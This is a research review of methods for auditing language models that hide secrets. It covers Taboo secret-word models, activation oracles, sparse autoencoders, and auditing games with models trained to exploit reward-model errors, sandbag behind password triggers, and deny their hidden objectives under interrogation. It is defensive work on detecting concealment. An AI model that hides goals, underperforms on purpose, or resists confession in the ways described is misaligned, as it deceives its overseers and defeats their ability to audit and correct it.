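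The objection also applies to prefill after play. The conversation already contains three hints when the model has to complete "My secret word is", so the model might infer the word from the text, as any reader would. Cywiński and colleagues think the hints "warm up" the model, so that it is actively processing its secret. Giving the original Gemma the same conversations and openings would help separate the two explanations. If it also completed the sentence with the right word, the success of prefill would be weak evidence of what the Taboo model had learned.

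The main text names Gemma 3 12B as the model that did the guessing, but the appendix names Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote the training conversations. If Gemini did the guessing, the 95% may be partly due to the hints being in its own style.

The direct questions and the activation readings tested the model in different situations, so the score of zero for direct questions doesn't show that activations reveal more than text does. The questions asked for the word, while the activation readings came from replies that hinted at it. The scoring also differed. A reply to a direct question counted as a success only if it contained the word, so one that gave an obvious hint without the word would have counted as a failure.

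A fairer comparison is between the second model and the logit lens, because both worked from replies to the same ten requests. The second model used the text of the replies and gave the right word 54.5% of the time, while the logit lens used the activations behind them and gave it 16.5% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the second model could interpret the hints, whereas the logit lens returned its top-ranked word without any check on whether it fitted. Even so, the study does not support the claim that reading activations works better than asking.

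### What five guesses add

With five guesses per attempt, the logit lens finds the word in 15 models. That count is competitive with prefill after play, but the comparison favors the logit lens because its ten attempts can produce up to 50 different candidates, while the black-box methods had one guess per attempt. Majority@10 for the logit lens falls from 25% to 20% with the extra guesses. The right word appears on more of the lists, but some other word usually appears more often.

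An auditor would therefore have to check the candidates without relying on the Taboo model, which is not supposed to confirm even a correct guess. The obvious check is to see which candidate fits the hints. This is much the same task as the second model's, except that the auditor starts with a shortlist.

The SAE test relied on knowing the secret words, which an auditor would not. Before scoring, the researchers searched by hand for the feature that best matched each of the 20 words, and they counted a guess as correct if that feature was among the strongest. For "dance" they found two suitable features and accepted either. An auditor would have to recognise the word from a feature's description or example texts, and would sometimes get it wrong.

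### Successes on a few words

The gap between accuracy and Pass@10 shows how unevenly the logit lens performed. If every attempt on every model had an independent 16.5% chance of success, ten attempts would find the word in about 84% of models:

$$1 - (1 - 0.165)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

The actual figure was 35%. All 33 correct readings came from seven of the 20 models, where the lens was right nearly half the time. Prefill after play shows a similar pattern, with all 115 correct answers coming from 14 models. The second model's 109 correct guesses were spread over 19 models.

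Repeating the attempt therefore helps someone who guesses from hints more than someone who uses the logit lens. The ten requests were nearly identical, so a model may have given similar replies. Or some words may take a form at layer 32 that the output matrix can't decode, as happened with several of the vectors Wang and colleagues examined. In that case, a different tool might help, but more prompts wouldn't.

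### Is the word really inside?

The study gives stronger support to the more modest claim that some of these models represent the word in their middle layers without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues' poster shows the "smile" model giving a hint about a curve that can set things straight. In this example, the probability of "smile" peaks in the middle layers, and the SAE feature for smiling is strongly active.

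Still, processing that hint might lead a model to represent the idea of a smile even if it had learned no secret. The May results can't rule this out, but later work on the same family of models makes it unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the original Gemma on the Taboo models' conversations and found clusters of activations that occurred only in the fine-tuned models. In 17 of 21 models, the hidden word was among the four words closest to at least one such cluster. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, read the activations before the model had written any hint and recovered the word or a related one in 51% to 80% of attempts, depending on the tool.

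It is also unclear whether the word is present only when someone asks for a hint. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues trained new Taboo models from four other open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They gave the models prompts that asked for the secret and used a tool to translate the activations into short descriptions. The descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions in the prompt, before any reply. They named another Taboo model's word at no more than 2.8% of positions, although the prompts were identical. So asking for the secret can bring the word into the activations even if the model then withholds it, though an auditor who read only one position would probably miss it.

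Cywiński and colleagues may have trained the May models in a way that made the word unusually easy to read from their activations. The training set they describe consists entirely of Taboo games, with no ordinary conversation. In an early draft of their October 2025 benchmark, they had also left out unrelated chat, and they later concluded that this had biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box tools "unrealistically effective" on the Taboo model. The May models probably had the same bias. If so, the logit lens and the SAE did worse than the best black-box methods despite an advantage they wouldn't normally have.

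On the poster, the researchers proposed building models whose secrets can't be inferred from their outputs. A second model that read only the replies would then be unable to work out the secret, but prefill and the activation-reading tools might still reveal it.

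## Models trained to read another model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it what word the other model is hiding and get a sentence in reply, whereas the logit lens and sparse autoencoders return lists of words or features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested the approach on the three kinds of secret-keeping models in Cywiński and colleagues' benchmark: the Taboo models, the gender models, and the Side Constraint model, which follows hidden instructions written in Base64.

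### How an oracle reads

The oracle is a copy of the original model with a LoRA adapter for its new task. To question a Taboo model, the auditor sends that model a prompt, such as a demand for the word, and records the residual stream at the middle layer for every token. The auditor then writes a separate prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer's number, a question mark as a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" While the oracle processes this prompt, the program adds one recorded activation at each placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer:

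$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, $v$ is the recorded activation, and $h'$ is what the oracle's remaining layers receive. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ and adds it to $h$. If $h = (0, 5)$ and $v = (30, 40)$, the lengths are 5 and 50, so $v$ is rescaled to $(3, 4)$ and $h'$ is $(3, 9)$. A recorded activation of $(60, 80)$ would give the same result, because the oracle receives the direction of each activation but not its length. Rescaling also lets the oracle take in vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations. An earlier method overwrote the placeholder's activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

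The adapter has to learn what these additions mean. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt (a developer's instructions to the assistant) | 64,000 | For example, what tone the assistant uses |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | For example, whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
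| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which words came before or after the recorded tokens |

Examples for predicting nearby words can come from any text, so this part of the training is easy to extend. It also seems to help with other questions. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained on 400,000 examples did better on most tests when 60% of the examples were text prediction than when none were.

The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model. To name a Taboo word, it has to identify a word that isn't in the prompt, using activations from a fine-tuned model that wasn't used in its training.

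### Results on the three secret-keepers

Karvonen and colleagues used the benchmark's direct prompts, which demand the secret and which the models have learned to deflect.

| Secret-keeper | Made from | Activation oracle | Best earlier white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 4% (based on the logit lens) |
| Side Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 52% (based on the logit lens) |
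| User Gender | Gemma 2 9B | 97% | about 87% (SAE) |

The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception is probably the Side Constraint task. According to a comment in the online discussion of *Activation Oracles*, adversarial prompts work on the model used in that task because it has learned to decode Base64, so it can write out the whole instruction.

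The Taboo comparison may have tested the tools on different sets of words. Karvonen and colleagues copied the earlier tools' scores from the benchmark instead of rerunning the tools. They describe 20 Taboo models, but the copied scores seem to cover only three words. In the May study, the logit lens worked on some words and never on others, so a tool's score depends heavily on which words are tested. A tool that always recovered one word and never the others would score 33% on a set of three words but only 5% on a set of 20. The gap between 21% and 4% is therefore weak evidence of how much better the oracle reads any given word.

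The other two comparisons have smaller problems. GPT-4.1 shortened the oracle's answers about the Side Constraint to a short phrase before scoring. For the gender models, the oracle had to choose between "Male" and "Female", and its training had included 48,000 classification questions about gender. That training wasn't essential, because an oracle trained only on system prompts reached 91%, but only at the best of several learning rates (which set how fast training changes the weights). The next best gave 65%.

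The oracle was simpler to use, since it needed one question per secret, while the benchmark's tools needed pipelines of up to four steps. But to write the questions, the auditor had to know what kind of secret to look for. Karvonen and colleagues also ran a test without this requirement, on six models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on a harmless request for a joke, and asked what was happening in the text. An agent built on GPT-5 used the answers to work out what the training had been about. It averaged about 2 out of 5, a score that corresponds to identifying the topic without noticing anything wrong with the advice. An earlier method that needed tuning for each task did equally well. Higher scores may have been impossible because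 most of these models behaved normally outside their topic.

### Reading or guessing?

The oracle's answers are hard to check because it answers fluently even when it has found nothing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly because its training never taught it to express uncertainty. Even a correct answer may not come from reading the other model's hidden knowledge. The oracle may have recovered the text behind the activations and drawn the conclusion any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion, and the training on nearby words directly rewards it. The oracle may also have answered from its own knowledge, since it is a capable language model itself.

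Neither explanation works well for the Taboo models, because their prompts don't contain the secret words or anything else that would lead a reader to say "gold" for one model and "moon" for another. The Side Constraint is a less clean test because its prompt includes the encoded instruction. An oracle that recovered the encoded text and could decode Base64 would not need to read the other model's interpretation of it.

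Karvonen and colleagues tested the objection more directly with invented people. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional characters, shuffling the details so that a name gave no clue to them. A character named Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy. The oracle received activations from a sentence that contained only the name, and had to state the person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, against about 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore got some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong. The fine-tuned models may be partly responsible, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

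The objection is much harder to dismiss when the secrets are not planted. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the published oracles to Qwen3 models that had not been trained to keep a secret for the test. In one control, they asked an oracle the same questions without giving it any activations. On three topics that Qwen censors, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. The oracle had been made from Qwen and already knew the censored facts. Nine answers are very few, but they are enough to show that a correct answer on such topics is not by itself evidence that the oracle read the activations.

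Another control kept the words the same but varied the information given to the model. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B problems with or without a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning on both versions and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it identified the missing fact at most once. The oracle seems to respond to the words alone. Alternatively, the activations at those few words may have carried no trace of the missing fact, in which case no tool could have found it there.

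Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen3 32B was about to reconsider its reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. As a further control, they gave an ordinary language model only the preceding text, and it could match half of these answers. The other half, about 5% of the total, might reflect information the oracle read from the activations.

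The oracle did clearly outperform a text-only reader in one test. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector to Qwen's activations that was too weak to change its text noticeably. The oracle mentioned the sea and its mysteries, while a model reading the text found nothing unusual. The researchers suggest that the oracle's ability to detect such a vector explains the good results on planted secrets, because fine-tuning on a narrow task may also add a strong, constant vector to the activations. If they are right, success on Taboo is little evidence of how well an oracle would follow a brief thought in the middle of a long piece of reasoning.

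Better training data may help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training on text the model itself wrote, with questions that can't be answered just by recovering nearby words. These changes modestly reduced vagueness and false answers.

### Looking the answer up

Instead of training a model to read activations, Balasubramanian and Feizi built a database of 26 million Gemma 2 9B activations from about 3,900 ordinary documents. They stored each activation with the text around its token. To find a Taboo word, their program looks up the ten stored activations closest to the Taboo model's, and GPT-4o mini reads the accompanying passages and names their common theme. An auditor can read the same passages to see whether they support the guess, which should make the guess easier to check than a trained reader's.

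For gender, the program computes a direction from contrasting sentences and measures how far fine-tuning moved the activations along it:

$$u = \frac{\bar{v}_{\text{female}} - \bar{v}_{\text{male}}}{\lVert \bar{v}_{\text{female}} - \bar{v}_{\text{male}} \rVert} \qquad\qquad s = (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}) \cdot u$$

Here $\bar{v}_{\text{female}}$ and $\bar{v}_{\text{male}}$ are the average activations for the two sets of sentences, and both $h$ vectors come from words such as "my" in the user's message. A positive $s$ means female and a negative $s$ means male. This calculation requires the original model as well as the suspect one, and the auditor must already suspect that the secret is about gender.

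| Method (all on Gemma 2 9B) | Hidden word, 20 models | User's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 80% | 91% |
| Retrieval | 73% | 94% |
| SAE | 51% | 72% |

Balasubramanian and Feizi claim in their abstract that retrieval outperforms both oracles and SAEs at secret elicitation. Their results support this for gender, but the oracle does better on the hidden word. Their SAE was also weaker than it needed to be, scoring 58% on direct questions about gender, far below the earlier-layer SAE in Cywiński and colleagues' benchmark.

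Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Gemma scored 21% on hidden words in their own test and 80% in Balasubramanian and Feizi's. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked the Taboo models for hints, which makes a model use its word, whereas Karvonen and colleagues demanded the word and got refusals. Balasubramanian and Feizi also read a single well-chosen token and accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame". An auditor could copy their choice of prompt and token, but the looser scoring only raises the reported score.

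Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that the oracle's success on this task is also largely retrieval, since one lookup recovers most of what the oracle does. The result shows that the activation behind a hint lies close to ordinary activations on the same subject, so finding the word takes little interpretation. But the oracle could still reach the answer in a different way from the lookup, and the comparison leaves out the refusals, where the word is harder to find.

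Another of their tests suggests that oracles rely on surface cues. They tested how well each method detected ten concepts, such as references to JSON (a data format), by measuring the probability that a text with the concept scored higher than one without it. When the texts without the concept were closely related to it, such as code that handles data but never mentions JSON, the oracle's figure fell from 0.88 over all texts to 0.76, while retrieval's fell only from 0.89 to 0.86. However, the oracle received one average over the whole text, while the retrieval program could use the single token that matched best.

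### Oracles that leave a word out

An oracle can also fail to report information that is present in the activations it reads. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the original model, without the secret, which is always available when researchers plant the secret themselves. If a model learned a secret during its main training, there may be no version without it, and the auditor would have to train the oracle on the suspect model.

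Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this on Taboo models made from Qwen3-8B. They used five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book") and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each Taboo model, with the same questions and answers every time. They then gave the oracles activations from replies to several kinds of prompt, including requests for hints, demands for the word and unrelated questions. One might expect an oracle to read best the model it was trained on. It read that model worst:

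| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that give hints willingly and were fine-tuned only on Taboo data. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

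The oracle's blind spot is specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. A linear probe on one of the oracle's late layers could still identify which word was present, well above chance, although the logit lens often ranked the word low at that layer. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle's 36 layers recovered the word most effectively.

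A plausible explanation is that the hidden word affects every activation such an oracle is trained on but is almost never the right answer to a question, so training rewards the oracle for ignoring the word. If so, the same would happen with any secret that is constantly present in the suspect model, which is the kind an auditor would hope to find easily. The evidence covers five words and one small model. The oracles also differed from Karvonen and colleagues' design, since they received the activations at layer 18 instead of near the start. Even so, if an oracle trained on a suspect model doesn't mention a concept, an auditor can't conclude that the concept is absent.

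### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens has no knowledge of its own to guess from and no training that could teach it to leave a word out. Its weakness is that it decodes a middle layer as if that layer used the same coordinates as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with one extra matrix per layer, $J_l$:

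$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \operatorname{norm}(J_l h_l)\big) \qquad\qquad J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It records how much each number in the final layer's activation at token $t'$ would change after a slight change to each number in layer $l$'s activation at token $t$. The average is over 1,000 ordinary prompts, all positions $t$, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the formula is the ordinary logit lens.

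Suppose an early layer of the invented model with the secret word "gold" stores its second and third numbers in swapped order, so its activation is $(5, 1, 7)$ instead of the $(5, 7, 1)$ a later layer would have. The logit lens gives "the" a probability of 79% and "gold" 11%. If the later layers swap the two numbers back, $J_l$ contains that swap, and the Jacobian lens gives "gold" the same 67% as before. In a real model the later layers do something different for every prompt, so $J_l$ captures only their average effect. Gurnee and colleagues want the average because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with how it uses the word in that context. Including later tokens also lets the lens pick up words the model might say further on, which is more useful for finding a secret than predicting the next word.

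Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the lens's top word at several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". Its output closely matched the logit lens's in the last several layers. It also gave readable words in earlier layers where the logit lens did not, but its output was noise in roughly the first third of the model. They found the logit lens quite useful too, though somewhat less reliable. Like the logit lens, the basic version returns only single tokens.

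The lens is designed to find what a model is ready to put into words, but a model can also use information that isn't in that form. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a story in the past tense without the word "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when the prompt included a question about when the events took place.

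## From secret words to hidden objectives: audits by people and by agents

A hidden word is an unusually convenient secret for auditors because it fits in one token, a Taboo model needs it for every hint, and the auditor knows in advance that there is a word to find. A concealed goal may have none of these properties. For example, no single token expresses the aim of making users emotionally attached.

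A goal may also affect the model only in some situations. *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of models with hidden behaviours, includes models that give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. If one conversation in 500 involves such a researcher, an auditor who holds 50 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. Reading activations doesn't avoid this problem, because a model that isn't acting on a goal may not be representing it either.

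An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether it conceals anything. Detecting concealment requires distinguishing the model from ones that have odd habits but conceal nothing. Identifying what the model conceals is a separate task, which requires choosing the right explanation from an enormous number of possible ones. An auditor can succeed at one task and fail at the other. A probe may indicate deception without showing what it is about, and an auditor may correctly describe a model's constant flattery without any evidence that the model hides it.

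### A model that exploits its graders

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four human teams to identify the hidden objective of a model that had learned to exploit errors in reward models. Developers use reward models, which imitate human ratings, to score a chat model's replies during training. These scores differ systematically from human judgement, so a chat model can raise its score with habits that people don't want.

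Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, following the original's training stages. Training began with invented documents describing 52 errors of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour film recommendations, needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The original model then learned from sample replies and reinforcement learning to exploit the errors and hide that it did so. In the last stage, it learned to resist attempts to expose its objective.

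The documents also gave the model a reason for secrecy. One error they describe is that reward models give extremely low scores to replies that admit such flaws, so a model that pursues high scores should deny doing so. To check that the model had acquired an objective and not just a list of habits, the researchers left five errors out of the later training, so the model knew about them only from the documents. The Llama version came to exploit these five too.

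Three of the four teams uncovered the objective. It is harder to say how much they needed a sparse autoencoder, because the original model also leaked its secret through text. Samples revealed something about reward-model errors 1.2% of the time when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% of the time when it continued a third-person passage about "the assistant". If samples were independent, 100 user messages would contain at least one such leak about 70% of the time, and 20 third-person passages about 91% of the time. An auditor could generate these samples with little effort, but would still have to notice the leak among many harmless ones.

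Neither of these methods worked on the Llama version. Before the final stage of training, it wrote user messages that complained about unnecessary decimal places and mentioned studies of the problem. Afterwards it wrote bland ones, such as a question about the assistant's purpose, and both leak rates fell to nearly zero. The final stage trained only the assistant's replies, so this result suggests that a denial the model learns when it writes as the assistant can carry over when it writes in other roles.

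The sparse autoencoder used on the original model had an advantage of its own, because its training included the invented documents. A developer with access to all the training data could do the same, but most outside auditors couldn't. For the Llama version, the researchers used Goodfire's SAE, which had never seen the documents. They added up each feature's strength at the token that marks the assistant's turn, over all the prompts in one of the training sets, and inspected the 20 strongest features:

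$$A_f = \sum_{x \in D} a_f(x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $a_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$ on prompt $x$. One of the 20 features was active wherever the model exploited an error, for example when it put a country's population in brackets or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. This suggests that the model had linked many unrelated habits to one idea, which would be strong evidence of an objective.

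An auditor might well have overlooked this feature, because the passages that typically activate it give little reason to suspect a hidden objective. The researchers introduce it as related to reinforcement learning, but on ordinary text it responds mainly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry terms, and only partly to machine learning. They could see what the tokens that activated it had in common because they knew the 52 errors. They ran no auditing game with this version and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

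Repeated trials with automated auditors give better evidence that interpretability mattered. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that played the original game with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were both key to winning.

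Anthropic developed the agent on the same game that it used for testing, and the agent lost track of long investigations in ways that people don't, so the tools it needed may not be the ones a human team needs. Semantic search also depended on how the researchers had planted the objective, because the training data contained documents that spelled out the secret. If a goal arose from rewards alone, there might be no such document to find. The 2025 audit shows that people can name a concealed objective, but it gives little support to the claim that only a sparse autoencoder could have exposed it.

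### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested the detection of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. Unlike the auditors in the hidden-objective game, the blue team knew what kind of concealment to look for.

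The red team made its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B. Each performed at full strength only if the prompt contained a "password". Cedar's was a string of unused special tokens, and Oak's was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. The passwords let the red team prove that the models still had the abilities they were hiding. The red team also gave some models harmless but suspicious habits, to penalize a blue team that flagged anything odd.

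The blue team, three or four people, had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and then another 80 with it. Their overall estimates that each model was sandbagging show how badly the first phase went:

| Model | What the red team had done | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (Llama 3.3 70B) | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
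| Oak (Llama 3.3 70B) | Trained it to underperform on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab (Devstral Small) | Added double negatives; no sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Maple (Mistral Large) | Added switches between languages; no sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Yew (Llama 3.1 8B) | Added layers that do nothing; no sandbagging | 95% | 95% |

Only the verdict on Oak was right in the first phase, and those on Cedar and Maple were right in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three of the five verdicts right. The rules required an estimate of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an innocent model, so the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence to win. In its report on the first phase, the team still concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

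Most of these errors came from black-box methods. The red team had trained Cedar to match the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, gives to each possible next token, so Cedar's mistakes looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct number, with it. Its reasoning for the wrong answer looked ordinary. The innocent models looked more suspicious. Yew is just Llama 3.1 8B with its size inflated, and the blue team suspected it because they expected better performance from a model that large.

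The blue team also tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, hoping that a sandbagger's scores would jump. Innocent models often improved as much as Cedar or more. However, one prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking test by 8 percentage points, which made the team more suspicious of Oak, and Oak was in fact a sandbagger. Asking the models to incriminate themselves and having them write the user's messages both failed. An analysis after the game found that the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the innocent models.

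Activations told the blue team more about Cedar. They trained probes on each model's own activations, using pairs of prompts in which the model plays an honest or a dishonest character. A probe's score for a reply $R$ is, in simplified form,

$$s = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} w \cdot h_t - m$$

where $w$ is the direction that separates honest from dishonest examples, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $m$ is a baseline from harmless conversations. On Cedar the scores were high across many of the tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the password was present. No other model had such consistently high scores. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives also triggered them, as the red team had hoped, and a small, unrepresentative baseline made Maple look deceptive. On Oak, the probes failed altogether, with scores no higher during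 sandbagging than with the password.

The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only afterwards. On both sandbaggers, some of the strongest features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. An auditor who took such features as signs of withheld ability could easily have accused the original Llama too, because its strongest feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it wasn't sandbagging and had refused nothing. Adding noise to the weights didn't clearly reveal sandbagging either. The best accuracy under noise was on average 1.09 times the normal accuracy on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it wasn't, and the two ranges overlapped widely.

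Training worked best. The blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, which it had no time to train, on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much the model's score on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose steeply. The same procedure would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it on that test. Training also improved some innocent models, including Baobab by 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect Baobab. Oak's 35 points would have been misleading as well, since its password raised its score by only 13.

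A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could therefore train it first and measure it afterwards, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. That doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a model is deceptive, for whom false positives matter a great deal, especially if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 sandbag, and a test flags 90% of them and 20% of the rest. It will flag 45 models that sandbag and 190 that don't, so about four in five flagged models will be false positives. The game had far too few models to estimate such rates.

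The sandbaggers were also unusual in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. The red team had trained underperformance directly into the weights, so the models didn't need to reason about it and may not have known they were doing it. If so, persuading them to confess may have been hopeless. An easier trial game supports this to some extent. Its sandbaggers included models trained on replies from a model instructed to underperform, and they sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. The blue team exposed one of the two by reading transcripts, came to suspect the other somewhat through prompting, and accused no innocent model.

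### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Each game had so few models that nobody could tell whether a tool had failed in general or only against a particular secret. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to fix this with *AuditBench*, in which auditors again have to name the hidden behaviour. The 14 behaviours range from flattery and self-promotion to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B and two methods to train the resulting models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

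One way of planting uses 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. The other uses 3,000 sample conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To train against confession, the researchers had another model interrogate a stand-in that was following instructions to show the behaviour, sometimes with prefilled openings such as the start of a "secret goal description". They then had a model rewrite any confession to remove what it gave away. In the milder training, the target only imitated the cleaned replies. The stronger training used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from good and bad examples, so it also penalised the original confessions. Each step produced its own adapter, and the final model adds both to the original weights:

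$$W' = W + B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2$$

The first correction contains the behaviour and the second the habit of denying it.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them captured the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, and because every target had a planted behaviour, *AuditBench* does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The design's strength is that the agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

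| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour (Llama 3.3 70B) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefill, user persona sampling or raw text completion, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Prefill with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
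| Raw text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

Ordinary conversation already exposed behaviours that show up in most replies, such as flattery. The agent named the flattery without extracting a confession, by describing what it saw. (An objection raised with Pando, another benchmark, is that prompting can reveal the answer in audits like this one.)

In raw text completion, the model continues a text that has no user or assistant turns. The method did not help the agent until a helper model wrote the prompts. The helper generated 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, on which the agent succeeded in 87% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 83% after the stronger. This is unsurprising, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour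 will tend to write more of them when given the start of one. On models trained on conversations, the tools with a helper brought only modest gains, which largely disappeared after KTO.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prefills were the most useful. On models trained on conversations, with the same mild training, the average stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, agents with a white-box tool did 3 to 4 points worse than agents with chat alone. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

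How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the agent named the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest training combination (documents and milder training) and in 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO). On the hardest combination, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. A tool tested only on the easy models could therefore appear to work, then fail on a model with the same secret.

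The first version of *AuditBench* also contained an error in its training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user message where the assistant's reply belonged, so some models began to invent user messages in ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Their March 2026 announcement had put the success rate for chat alone at about 37%, and the corrected figure is 35.5%.

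### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can return good evidence that the agent fails to turn into the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They found it by testing each tool's output separately from the agent's investigation. In one test, a model made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the tool's output alone. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output pointed to it. Several tools that scored well on such tests gave the agent little help.

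Part of the gap arises because agents don't make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never used it. With prefill, the agent often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. This explains why a helper model raised success so much without adding any new kind of access.

A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it asked the target only about a third as many questions as it did without them. It more often spotted models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone), but less often spotted those that give heavy weight to animal welfare (37 of 64, against 60). Steering the target towards honesty did more damage. It often made the target report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time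 investigating them.

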